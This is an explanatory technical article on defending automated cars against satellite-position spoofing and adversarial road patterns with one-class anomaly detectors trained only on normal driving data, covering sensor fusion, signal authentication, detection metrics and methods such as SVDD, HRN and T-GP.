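# Detecting satellite-position spoofing and adversarial road patterns in autonomous vehicles with models trained on normal data

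## How an automated car finds its place on the road, and how it can be deceived

An automated car follows a lane by combining its position on a map with a camera view of the road ahead. It computes its position from satellite signals and from sensors that measure its own movement, and a neural network picks out the lane markings in the camera image. An attacker can corrupt both sources without touching the car. Counterfeit satellite signals can shift the computed position, and a pattern laid on the road can make the network mark a lane where there is none.

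One line of defence relies mainly on one-class detectors, which are models trained only on recordings of normal driving, without attacks. The detector gives each new input an anomaly score, which measures how far the input departs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. This approach needs no examples of attacks, which are scarce, and no guess about what the next attack will look like.

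### From the sensors to the steering

Driving software usually has four parts: localization, perception, planning and control (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). Their paper, *ADS-Lead*, presents a one-class detector meant to cover both satellite-position spoofing and adversarial road patterns.

Localization begins with GNSS (global navigation satellite system, the general name for GPS, Galileo and similar services). According to the European Space Agency (ESA) in *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026), a receiver needs two inputs: the navigation message, which is the information each satellite sends, and the ranging measurement, which is the time the signal takes to arrive. The receiver computes its position from the orbits of several satellites and the travel times of their signals.

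That position can be metres off among tall buildings, and it disappears in tunnels. So the car adds other sensors. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation many times a second, but small errors pile up when software adds those measurements together over a long stretch. Wheel sensors give speed. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures the shapes around the car, and the software matches them to a stored map. Sensor fusion combines all of this into one estimate of position. In a common arrangement the motion sensors carry the estimate forward from one instant to the next, and each new GNSS or lidar reading then corrects it:

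new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

Here K is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the software treats the reading as more reliable than the prediction. Suppose the prediction puts the car in the middle of the lane and GNSS puts it a metre to the left. With K at 0.1 the estimate moves ten centimetres to the left, and with K at 0.9 it moves ninety. Fusion therefore reduces the effect of a false GNSS reading but doesn't eliminate it, and researchers have found moments when a false reading can outweigh all the other inputs.

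While the car estimates its position, its perception software interprets the surroundings. To find the lane, a neural network labels the lane boundaries in a camera image, and the software derives the centre line from them. Other networks read traffic signs and locate obstacles. The planning software uses the position, the map and the perceived surroundings to produce a collision-free path, which the control software turns into steering, throttle and brake commands.

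Cars differ in how much they rely on each source. A lane-keeping assistant may steer by the camera alone, while Baidu's Apollo, the driving software that Han and colleagues attacked in simulation, relies heavily on its map position. In either case, an error in the source leads to an error in steering. If the computed position is half a metre to the left of the true one, the controller steers half a metre to the right to compensate, which leaves the car off centre while its software shows it in the middle of the lane.

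### Counterfeit signals and misleading patterns

Jamming and spoofing both interfere with GNSS. Jamming floods the radio frequencies so that receivers cannot pick up the real signals, according to *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a page by the EU's space agency, EUSPA. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) defines spoofing as sending false signals with the intent that the receiver take them for authentic ones, which may result in a false position, a false clock reading, or both.

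When a car's receiver is jammed, it stops delivering positions or delivers visibly poor ones, so the software can fall back on its other sensors. Spoofing is much harder to notice because the receiver keeps delivering positions that look normal.

An adversarial pattern is a physical pattern designed to make a neural network misread a scene. Dirt, tar seams and worn paint can also confuse a lane detector, but only by accident. The designer computes an adversarial pattern against a network, adjusting it until the network's output moves in the intended direction. Han and colleagues used two digital versions. One was a 100-by-100-pixel square that covered about 7 percent of a 512-by-288-pixel image. The other changed size with its distance from the camera, as an object on a real road would appear to.

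Appearance is not enough to tell a hostile patch from a harmless stain, since at least one published attack disguises its patch as road dirt. This matters particularly for one-class detectors because they measure how unusual an input is, and a harmless stain may be just as unusual as a hostile patch.

### What the attacker controls

Any claim about detection depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. In Han and colleagues' spoofing experiments, the attacker follows the victim's car and interferes with its GNSS reception to try to steer it into the curb or the opposite lane. The road has no obstacles, so only the computed position influences the car's motion. In their lane experiments, the attacker can place a patch on the road but has no access to the car's computers.

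Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, limit the attacker in a similar way. Their attacker can alter the position, heading or state of motion that GNSS reports, but not the camera images or the readings of speed, forward acceleration and rate of turn. They consider a GNSS trace that shows a left turn during a right turn, a position that freezes while the car drives on, and a position that wanders while the car stands still. They leave out drifts too gentle to change the apparent manoeuvre and attacks that also corrupt the other sensors.

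Trusting the motion sensors is reasonable when the attacker only sends radio signals from outside the car, because a counterfeit satellite signal does not directly affect an accelerometer. But this reasoning applies to raw sensor readings, and software often uses processed values instead. Han and colleagues, for example, monitor IMU messages from Apollo's fusion component, which takes GNSS data as input. A false position can alter such values through the fusion calculation, or by causing the car to swerve when it steers by the wrong position.

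### How common spoofing is

Interference with GNSS is routine in 2026. ESA describes daily reports of jamming and spoofing in many regions, including Europe, particularly in or near conflict zones. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) reports that malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the previous quarter, and links to the monitoring company GPSPatron for the count. That total covers every kind of interference, not only spoofing.

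In October 2026 NBC News reported that thieves had taken more than $100 million in data-centre equipment from US trucking since June. Ars Technica summarised the story, and the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), a group that campaigns for backups to GPS, passed it on in *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026). According to the summary, the thieves mostly hijacked accounts on freight-listing websites, though the headline mentions only GPS spoofing. In one of the largest thefts, someone also spoofed the tracking coordinates. It is unclear from the summary whether they did this by radio or by feeding false coordinates into the tracking software. In either case, the target was a shipment's tracker rather than a vehicle's steering.

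These incidents show that the means and the motive exist, but not that anyone has steered an automated car out of its lane outside an experiment. The lack of such a report is not very reassuring, because few people are in a position to notice. ESA points out that existing interference data come from pilots and are available only where aircraft fly, and RNTF notes that the United States has no wide-area system for detecting GPS interference. The equipment is no great obstacle either, since Han and colleagues put the price of a low-end spoofing device at $200.

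### What signed signals cover

The most direct defence against forged satellite signals is to add a digital signature to the real ones. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, does this through its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025. The signature is part of the ordinary civilian signal, and compatible receivers use public keys to check that the navigation message came from Galileo unaltered. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to carry a tachograph, the device that records driving times, with OSNMA built in.

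OSNMA authenticates the message but not the ranging measurement, and a position depends on both. Its signature therefore does not cover a forgery that leaves the message intact and falsifies only the arrival times. The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges in *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) that the service lets a receiver identify data that fail the check but does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. A Finnish study, which RNTF relays in *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), found that strong jamming can degrade OSNMA itself.

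The European Union offers OSNMA only for uses that do not affect the safety of human life, unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it. It currently has no plans to certify receivers' implementations. Steering a car affects human safety, so under these terms OSNMA can be one layer of a car's defence but not the only one.

Galileo's next step is to authenticate the ranging signal too. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal of the future Signal Authentication Service for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed positions from it. The Norwegian test took place at Jammertest, an annual event where the authorities broadcast real jamming and spoofing signals so participants can test their equipment. Validation of the service is due in 2027.

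GPS is further behind with authentication. Its candidate protocol, Chimera, authenticates orbit data and range measurements together, according to *Navigation Technology Satellite*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The laboratory planned to test Chimera on an experimental satellite, NTS-3, which launched on 12 August 2025 (GPS World, *AFRL launches NTS-3 Vanguard on ULA Vulcan rocket*, 2025). In *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise*, Hansen and Skalski (2026) report that in April 2026 the US Department of Transportation was still working on requirements and an implementation strategy for the GPS satellites that cars use. They envisage authentication inside the newer civil signals, L1C, L2C and L5, and a separate channel for checking the navigation messages. However, *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (Mediate, 2026) reports that the older L1 C/A is the only fully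 operational civil signal, and that L2C and L5 are still labelled "use at risk".

Aldeen and colleagues state that the vast majority of automated vehicles on the road have older hardware that cannot process either OSNMA or Chimera. They give no count, but the claim is plausible given how recent OSNMA is. Receivers can look for other signs of forgery, such as a sudden jump in signal power or signals that all arrive from one direction. Power jumps are an unreliable sign in cities, where reflections off buildings also make the power fluctuate, and checking the signals' direction requires several antennas and special hardware.

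Better accuracy will not solve these problems. A study for ESA on automated and assisted driving, which RNTF summarises in *ESA study* (2026), lists availability, robustness and verification of positioning among the most important needs. A detector that compares GNSS positions with data from the car's own sensors provides a form of verification without requiring a new satellite signal.

### Why recordings of attacks are scarce

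A detector trained to tell attacks from normal driving needs many examples of both, but very few spoofing attacks have been recorded. Broadcasting counterfeit GNSS signals on a public road would endanger other users and break radio law in most countries, so live tests need official permission and a remote site like Jammertest's. Han and colleagues found no public dataset of GPS spoofing, so they made their own by running Apollo in a simulator on a virtual map of San Francisco. They gathered 32,115 samples of normal driving for training. For each simulated attack, they labelled only about the first 20 messages as abnormal, or roughly a quarter of a second at some 85 messages a second.

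Four years later, Aldeen and colleagues worked around the same shortage in a different way. They drove a real car around Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and edited the recorded GNSS coordinates, snapping the false tracks to real roads so that a map check would not expose them. The sensor data are realistic, but they acknowledge that edited coordinates cannot reproduce how a genuine spoofing signal interacts with the receiver's internal tracking.

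Adversarial patterns are easier to produce, since a researcher can paste one into any photograph of a road. Han and colleagues did this with TuSimple, a public collection of lane images. But pasted patterns lack the variety of the physical patches that real attackers would design and put on roads. A model trained on known attacks may also learn to recognize little beyond those attacks. Han and colleagues give this as their other reason for training only on normal data.

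### The measures

Researchers need some attacks, at least to test a detector, and they report the results as a few standard numbers. For example, a test might include 10,000 normal samples and 100 attacked ones, where a sample is one image or a short run of sensor readings. The detector might flag 90 of the attacked samples and 100 of the normal ones.

Recall is the share of attacked samples that the detector flags, here 90 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that it flags, here 1 percent. Precision is the share of flagged samples that were attacked, here 90 out of 190, or 47 percent. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 62 percent. The same detector can therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on which number its designers emphasize.

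All four measures depend on the threshold the designers set, unlike AUC, which is the probability that a random attacked sample scores as more anomalous than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm. A car moving at 54 kilometres an hour travels 15 metres during each second of delay.

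## Learning what is normal from data without attacks

A one-class detector has to draw a boundary around normal driving using only examples from inside it. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define the task in terms of probability. Suppose normal inputs follow a distribution with density p(x), which is high for common inputs and low for rare ones. An anomaly is any input x for which

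p(x) ≤ τ

where τ is a chosen cut-off. All other inputs make up the normal region. If the designer accepts a false-positive rate of α, the target is the smallest region that contains at least 1 − α of the probability. With α at 1 percent, that is the smallest region that holds 99 percent of normal inputs.

The word "smallest" is essential because a boundary wide enough to contain every possible input would avoid false alarms but miss every attack. Without attacks in the training data, the designer cannot count the misses and uses the size of the region as a stand-in. Ruff and colleagues show that if anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere among the possible inputs, a smaller region means fewer expected misses. That assumption is a fair default for random faults but a weaker one for attacks, because attackers choose their inputs.

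One-class classification learns the boundary of such a region directly, which takes less data than estimating the density everywhere. It assumes that the training data are clean, or nearly so. Ruff and colleagues note that recordings known with confidence to be entirely normal are rare in practice, and that hidden anomalies distort the boundary. This is a concern for driving data because a car that records its "normal" journeys in a region with routine GNSS interference may record some of that interference too.

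### How one-class detectors differ from other detectors

A classifier trained on labelled attacks learns a boundary between normal and attacked samples. This gives it an advantage when later attacks resemble those in its training data, and Ruff and colleagues report that even a few labelled anomalies can improve detection significantly. But the boundary also extends through parts of the input space where the classifier had no examples, so an unfamiliar attack may fall on the normal side. A one-class detector is supposed to treat those empty regions as abnormal by default.

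Out-of-distribution detection takes a classifier that sorts normal inputs into several classes, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs, and adds a test for inputs that belong to none of them. The classifier needs a class label for every training image, whereas a one-class detector only assumes that all of its training data is normal.

In a fixed physical consistency check, an engineer chooses a relation that should always hold and sets a tolerance for deviations from it. For example, the distance between two successive GNSS positions should match the distance the car's own sensors measured. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling* reviews several detectors for automated vehicles that work roughly this way. Some set a limit on the gap between predicted and reported movement, and others test whether a reported turn matches the car's actual turn.

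Such checks are not sharply distinct from one-class detectors. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes a method that sets its tolerance from the largest error recorded between GPS and the in-vehicle sensors. This amounts to a one-class rule with a single measurement, and it is fragile because one bad reading in the recordings can permanently loosen the tolerance. The two approaches also combine well, with the engineer choosing which mismatch to measure and the model learning which mismatches are normal.

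### A threshold worked out by hand

A small example shows how normal data alone can produce a threshold. The residual is the difference between the movement GNSS reports and the movement the onboard sensors report. Suppose that in normal driving it averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.10 metres in each of two directions, forward and sideways. Suppose also that the errors in the two directions are independent and Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell curve. A natural anomaly score is the squared normalised distance:

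score = (forward residual / 0.10)² + (sideways residual / 0.10)²

For data of this kind, the share of normal samples that score above t is e^(−t/2). Setting that share to 1 percent gives t = −2 × ln(0.01) = 9.21. On a plot of the two residuals, the boundary is a circle with a radius of 0.10 × √9.21, or about 0.30 metres.

A residual of (0.2, 0.1) metres scores 4 + 1 = 5 and passes. About 8 percent of normal samples score higher. A residual of (0.4, 0.1) metres scores 16 + 1 = 17 and raises an alarm. Only about one normal sample in 4,900 scores that high.

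Real residuals rarely follow a bell curve closely, and most detectors produce scores with no known formula for their distribution. The usual solution is to run the detector on normal recordings it did not train on and set the threshold at the value that 99 percent of the scores fall below. This works for any kind of score but becomes unreliable far out in the tail. With 1,000 held-out samples, a 99.9 percent threshold depends on the one or two highest scores. Overlapping samples make the threshold even less reliable, because 1,000 windows of sensor data that share most of their readings carry much less information than 1,000 separate ones.

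The choice of α is a trade-off, because a lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, a detector that scores 85 inputs a second would raise almost one false alarm a second.

### Drawing a boundary around the data

Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the training data in a ball. It looks for the centre c and radius R that minimise

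R² + (1 / νn) × Σ max(0, ‖xᵢ − c‖² − R²)

Here n is the number of training samples, xᵢ is one of them, and ‖xᵢ − c‖ is its distance from the centre. The first term favours a small ball, and the second penalises each sample left outside. The setting ν, between 0 and 1, controls the size of that penalty. It is also an upper limit on the share of training samples outside the ball, so it serves as a rough false-positive rate. A new input's score is its squared distance from the centre minus R². In the residual example, the ball would be close to the 0.30-metre circle.

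Most normal data have a less regular shape than a ball. For example, driving straight at high speed is normal and so is turning sharply at low speed, but turning sharply at high speed is not. SVDD handles this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The kernel lets SVDD fit its ball in a transformed space, where a ball can correspond to a curved or even divided region of the original measurements.

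The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) also uses a kernel, but fits a flat surface instead of a ball. It places the surface between the transformed training data and the origin, as far from the origin as it can, by minimising

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1 / νn) × Σ max(0, ρ − ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩)

where φ(x) is the transformed input, w is the direction the surface faces, ρ sets how far out it lies, and ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ measures how far the input extends in the direction of w. The score is ρ − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, which is positive on the origin's side. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HRN*, observe that this essentially treats the origin as the only negative example.

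Using the origin as the reference point makes sense with the common Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls with distance along a bell curve. An input far from every training sample has near-zero similarity to all of them, so ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is near zero and the input falls on the origin's side of the boundary. With this kernel, the one-class SVM and SVDD are equivalent. According to Ruff and colleagues, their boundary approaches the true density contour as the training data grow.

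An isolation forest uses neither distances nor kernels. It picks one measurement at random, cuts the data at a random value, and keeps cutting until each sample is alone. It repeats this to build many such trees. A sample far from the others needs few cuts, so the standard score is

score = 2^(−h / c)

where h is the average number of cuts that isolate the input and c is the average to expect for a tree of that size. For trees with 256 samples, c is about 10.2. An input that takes five cuts scores 0.71, and one that takes ten scores 0.51. The method is fast and needs little tuning. But each cut uses a single measurement, which is a handicap when every value is ordinary and only the combination is strange, such as a GNSS track that turns right while the car turns left.

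### Letting a network choose the features

Distances between raw images mean little. Two photographs of the same road, taken a moment apart, can differ in almost every pixel. Deep SVDD therefore trains a neural network φ to turn each input into a short list of numbers, and minimises the average distance of those lists from a centre c:

(1 / n) × Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

The score of a new input is its distance from the centre, c. A network that maps every input to c satisfies the training objective perfectly but detects nothing. Ruff and colleagues list several ways to prevent this collapse, including restricting the network's architecture, using frozen features learned on another task, and adding artificial anomalies to the training data. Much of the work in designing a deep one-class method goes into blocking such trivial solutions.

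An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses the input, and a decoder, which rebuilds it. Training minimises the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version, and this difference is also the anomaly score. The trivial solution is to copy the input, so designers usually prevent this by making the compressed version much smaller than the input. They expect the network to learn patterns specific to normal data and to rebuild anything else badly.

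*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this expectation can fail completely. Suppose the normal data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A network can compress each point to the average of its two numbers and rebuild it perfectly by writing that average twice. The point (1, 3) is rebuilt as (2, 2), so its error is large and the detector flags it. But (1000, 1000) is rebuilt exactly and has zero error, although it lies far from the training data. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders can fail in this way. They also find the same behaviour in non-linear autoencoders, because networks with the common ReLU activation can become linear outside the region covered by their training data.

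They found the same problem with images. After training an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, they searched for inputs that it rebuilt well and found a shape that resembled none of those digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal digit was 8.47, so the detector rated the shape as more normal than every genuine digit. The problem depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that testing on normal data alone cannot show whether a network will fail, and recommend searching for such inputs before relying on the network. An attacker with access to the network could run the same search.

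Shrinking the compressed version further does not solve the problem. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) describe how a network with too much freedom rebuilds anomalies that lie between groups of normal data. For example, a network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 may rebuild a 1 quite well. But if it has too little freedom, it discards valid differences between normal inputs and raises false alarms.

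One proposed method trains the model on deliberately distorted copies of normal inputs, pulling each reconstruction towards the clean original and away from the distorted copy. This improved detection on standard benchmarks, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to inputs close to the distortions used in training. The designer doesn't have to collect attacks, but still has to guess which kinds of departure from normal matter.

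### A single output for "normal"

HRN, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, drops both the ball and the reconstruction. Its network produces one number, f(x), which should be high for normal inputs. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

E[−log sigmoid f(x)] + λ E[‖∇f(x)‖ⁿ]

where E is the average over the normal training data. The first term is the negative log-likelihood, which falls as f rises: it is 0.69 at f = 0, 0.0067 at f = 5 and 0.00005 at f = 10. In the second term, the gradient ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input number, and ‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of that list. Hu and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.1 and the exponent n to 12.

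A network can bring the first term close to zero by calling every input normal. If it outputs 10 for every input, the loss is 0.00005, and because the training data contain no attacks, no example pushes the output down. Hu and colleagues tested this on three image collections. With the first term alone, the AUC was 0.55, 0.57 and 0.53, barely better than chance. Adding the penalty raised it to 0.81, 0.76 and 0.55. When they also rescaled each input to a standard length, it reached 0.98, 0.93 and 0.71. On the hardest collection, colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the rescaling raised the AUC far more than the penalty did.

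*Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data* (2022) credits the penalty with preventing collapse into a constant output. The penalty alone does not prevent this, because a constant output has a gradient of zero and incurs no penalty. The protection also depends on the network having no constant terms that could raise every output equally, as in the formula that Hu and colleagues analyse. If the input's length is at most 1, the output of such a network cannot exceed the length of its gradient, so a high output requires a steep gradient, which increases the penalty.

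With HRN's published settings, the compromise with the lowest loss has a gradient length of about 0.88, close to the 0.872 measured on handwritten digits. The sigmoid there is only about 0.71. HRN's output can rank inputs from more to less normal, but it isn't the probability that an input is normal.

Hu and colleagues chose λ and n by trying different values on the handwritten digits, then kept those values for all the other data. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *HRN* (2020), one reviewer objected that such a search exploits information about the anomalies. The same objection applies to many detectors that train only on normal data, because part of their performance may come from settings that their designers chose by looking at anomalies.

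### T-GP step by step

Han, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted HRN's idea to cars in *A Unified Anomaly Detection Methodology for Lane-Following of Autonomous Driving Systems*. ADS-Lead later reused their detector, T-GP ("transformer with gradient penalty"). The same design accepts both motion data and images.

For spoofing, the input is a window of ten consecutive IMU messages, each containing two horizontal accelerations, the rate of turn and the heading. At about 85 messages a second, this 10-by-4 table covers roughly 0.12 seconds, and the window moves forward one message at a time. The inputs do not include the GNSS position. T-GP is used to detect the jolt that a false position causes in the car's motion data. Han and colleagues preferred this to comparing GNSS with the IMU because errors build up in IMU-based positions.

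For traffic signs, T-GP divides each 32-by-32-pixel input image into 64 squares of 4 by 4 pixels. Each square becomes one row of numbers, as each IMU message does.

Road images are larger, so Han and colleagues cut each one into 100 tiles, scored every tile separately, and flagged the whole image if any tile was abnormal. This helps with small patches but requires a much stricter threshold for each tile. If each tile had a 1 percent false-positive rate and the tiles were independent, 63 percent of normal images would raise an alarm. Keeping the rate for whole images at 1 percent would require a rate of about 0.01 percent per tile. Neighbouring tiles show the same road and are not independent, so the designer should set the threshold using the false-positive rate for whole images.

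T-GP then turns each row into a short list of learned features, four numbers long in the motion version. It adds a code for each row's place in the sequence, since the order of events matters, and puts an extra row at the front to hold a summary of the whole window.

These rows enter a transformer encoder, a type of network layer used in modern language models. For each row, its main operation, self-attention, computes a weight for every row in the window and adds the weighted mixture to the original row. The encoder can therefore relate a change in acceleration at the seventh message to a change in the rate of turn at the third. Four sets of weights, called heads, are computed in parallel. A small network then processes each row. T-GP has only one such layer, and a final small network converts the summary row into the output f(x).

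Training minimises

E[−log sigmoid f(x)] + λ E[(‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)²]

with λ at 0.1 for motion data and about 1.5 for traffic signs, where values from 0.1 to 3 gave similar results. The first term is the same as in HRN. The second favours a gradient length of exactly 1, whereas HRN's penalty always favours a shorter gradient.

The network that outputs 10 for everything has a gradient of zero, so its penalty is (0 − 1)² = 1. With λ at 0.1, its total loss rises from 0.00005 to about 0.1, and a flat output no longer minimizes the loss. The penalty also discourages excessive sensitivity to the input, since a gradient length of 3 adds 0.4 to the loss.

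However, a function that varies with its input does not necessarily fall when the input becomes abnormal. Suppose an input has two numbers, each measured in standard deviations from its normal average, and the function is f(x) = x₁ + 10. Its gradient length is 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty, and the first term of the loss averages less than 0.0001. The loss is close to its minimum, yet the sigmoid is close to 1 for any input within a few standard deviations of normal.

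Setting a threshold on normal data only partly fixes this function, because the loss does not specify which departures from normal should lower the output. If the lowest 1 percent of normal outputs count as abnormal, the cut-off is about 7.67. The input (−3, 0) gives 7 and raises an alarm. But (3, 0), which is just as unusual, gives 13 and is therefore scored as exceptionally normal, and (0, 3) gives 10, the average output.

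An ideal score would be the signed distance to the boundary of the normal region, positive inside and negative outside. This function has a gradient length of 1, so T-GP's penalty encourages one property of an ideal score. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) prove that a network whose gradient length never exceeds 1 can learn the signed distance. However, their method requires artificial negative samples that fill the space outside the normal region. T-GP has no such samples and applies its penalty only at the normal training data, which leaves the output unconstrained where attacks are likely to lie.

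The evidence for the penalty is mixed. Hu and colleagues had tried it in HRN and reported "poor results" without figures, which a NeurIPS reviewer asked them to supply. Han and colleagues found that it beat the alternatives on traffic signs. But on spoofing, T-GP did not differ significantly in F1 from a version with an ordinary penalty on large weights. Both versions beat the methods without a transformer, so for motion data the transformer encoder probably matters more than the gradient penalty.

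### Whether attacks look unusual

All of these methods rely on attacks falling outside the normal region and normal driving staying inside it, but either assumption can be wrong.

In the residual example, suppose an attacker shifts the GNSS movement by a fixed amount in one direction while the usual random errors continue. With the threshold at 9.21, a shift of 0.1 metres triggers an alarm on about 4 percent of samples, compared with 1 percent in normal driving. A shift of 0.2 metres triggers one on about 20 percent, and a shift of 0.4 metres on about 87 percent. If the shift is small enough, even a better method of drawing the boundary can't reliably distinguish the attack from ordinary error using a single sample.

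Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, start from the problem that individual GNSS readings can remain plausible while their mismatch with the car's motion gradually grows. Ruff and colleagues call this a group anomaly, a series that is abnormal even though each point in it is normal. Detecting it requires scoring the series over a period long enough for the mismatch to stand out. T-GP's window of 0.12 seconds is very short for this.

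Images pose a similar difficulty. Ruff and colleagues point out that, pixel by pixel, a dog can look more like a cat with similar fur than cats of different breeds look like each other. A patch disguised as road dirt exploits the same weakness. It is harmful because of its effect on the lane detector, which a model of the road's normal appearance does not measure.

Harmless events can also fall outside the region. Ruff and colleagues mention a distinction between an outlier, a rare sample from the normal distribution, and an anomaly in the narrow sense, which comes from a different process. With cats as the normal class, a rare breed is an outlier and a dog is an anomaly. Detection methods treat the two alike because both have low density. For a car, an emergency stop or a deep pothole is an outlier. A false alarm at such a moment could be dangerous, because Han and colleagues propose responses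 that include stopping the car and asking the driver to take over.

Adding more rare events to the training data reduces these false alarms but also makes the detector less sensitive. Suppose the car enters a street between tall buildings, where the standard deviation of the residual doubles to 0.20 metres. With the old threshold, 32 percent of normal samples raise an alarm. If the designer recalibrates the detector for this street, the radius grows to about 0.61 metres and the false alarms return to 1 percent. But the residual of (0.4, 0.1) metres, which scored 17 before, now scores 4.25 and raises no alarm.

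Letting the normal region depend on context can ease this trade-off, with a wide region among tall buildings and a narrow one on an open road. The detector then needs a reliable way to tell where the vehicle is without using the GNSS position it is checking.

The choice of input can help even more. Emergency stops are rare in acceleration data, so a detector that uses raw motion data may flag one. But GNSS and the onboard sensors both register the stop, so the residual, or the difference between their readings, stays small. A false GNSS movement increases the residual because it doesn't affect the onboard readings, as long as they remain independent of GNSS. The assumption that attacks look unusual is therefore much safer for the residual than for the motion itself.

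## Recognising a false position by comparing it with the car's motion

A false position can leave traces in four places: the radio signal, the track that the receiver reports, the difference between that track and the onboard sensors' readings, and the car's movement once it follows the wrong position. A check on the signal can raise an alarm before the false position reaches the driving software, whereas a detector that monitors the car's movement can do so only after the attack has begun to affect that movement.

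### Checks inside the receiver

A receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and correct its clock, and it usually picks up more. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses the extra signals to check for errors. It computes a position from all the satellites and then checks whether each measured distance fits that position. RAIM can detect a single faulty satellite because its distance is inconsistent with the others. But as Aldeen and colleagues point out, a sophisticated spoofer can pass this check by forging a whole set of consistent distances.

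Receivers can also inspect the shape of the signal. To measure a travel time, a receiver slides a stored copy of the satellite's code along the incoming signal until the two match, which produces a sharp peak. A counterfeit signal that overlaps the real one can distort this peak, but a reflection off a building can distort it too.

A one-class detector can learn from clean recordings which combinations of signal strength, noise and satellite count normally occur together. In tests, autoencoders trained only on authentic GPS data have reached about 95 percent accuracy, with about 7 percent of their alarms false. On the road, where attacks are much rarer than in a test set, a far larger share of alarms would be false. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) instead uses a generated dataset that contains both clean and spoofed signals.

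Signal checks need no motion sensors and work even when the car is parked. But normal reception varies with the antenna, the street and the trees overhead, so clean recordings from one place may not show what is normal in another.

### Judging the reported track on its own

Some detectors use only the positions a vehicle reports over time. They suit cases where data from the vehicle's other sensors is unavailable, for example when a roadside computer or another car receives the positions by radio.

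Ying, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection on Intersection Movement Assist using One-Class Classification*, built such a detector for a system that warns drivers about to enter a junction if an approaching car seems to be on a collision course. The system uses the positions and speeds that connected cars broadcast. In the attack they studied, a car stays in the inner lane of a roundabout while its falsified positions show it moving into the outer lane. The driver at the entrance gets a false warning and may brake suddenly, which can cause a rear-end crash.

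Roadside cameras had recorded the tracks of real vehicles at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with one position every 0.4 seconds. Ying and colleagues trained on 1,025 of these tracks and kept 1,539 for testing. They generated 490 attacked tracks by computer, limiting their acceleration and rate of turn so that they would resemble real driving.

Their detector reduces each track to five numbers: the average and maximum sideways acceleration, the average sideways speed, the average forward acceleration and the maximum rate of turn. A small neural network learns to tell these numbers apart from random ones, which stand in for anomalies. The network never trains on an attack, but Ying and colleagues picked the five numbers from a list of ten by checking which combination scored best on the test set, which includes attacks. The results are therefore probably somewhat too favourable.

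When the detector had the complete tracks, it caught 488 of the 490 attacks and raised false alarms on 8 of the 1,539 normal tracks. A live system can't wait for the complete track, so in the live test the detector raised an alarm after two abnormal results in a row. It caught all 314 attacks and flagged 14 normal tracks, or 0.91 percent. On average the alarm came 1.6 seconds after the attack began, about half a second before the false warning would have gone out. That is too short for a driver to react, but software could use the time to withhold the warning.

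The perfect recall excludes the fastest attacks because the live test required tracks of at least five points. Only 314 of the 490 attacks entered the test, and counting all the others as missed would lower the recall to 64 percent. At a roundabout that 10,000 cars use each day, the false-positive rate of 0.91 percent would produce about 90 false alarms a day.

The location also made the false track easier to detect. Drivers are not allowed to change lanes inside this roundabout, so a track that changes lanes differs from nearly all the training data. On an ordinary road, where lane changes are common, the same false track could look normal.

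Yang, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection Against GPS Spoofing Attacks on Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, predict the normal track instead of summarising the observed one. They use learning from demonstration, in which a model learns how people normally drive from recorded journeys. A statistical test then measures how far the observed track departs from the prediction. They tested the method on the roundabout data and on KAIST, another real driving dataset, against attacks on junction warnings and sensor fusion. They report that it detected almost all the attacks in time, with few false alarms.

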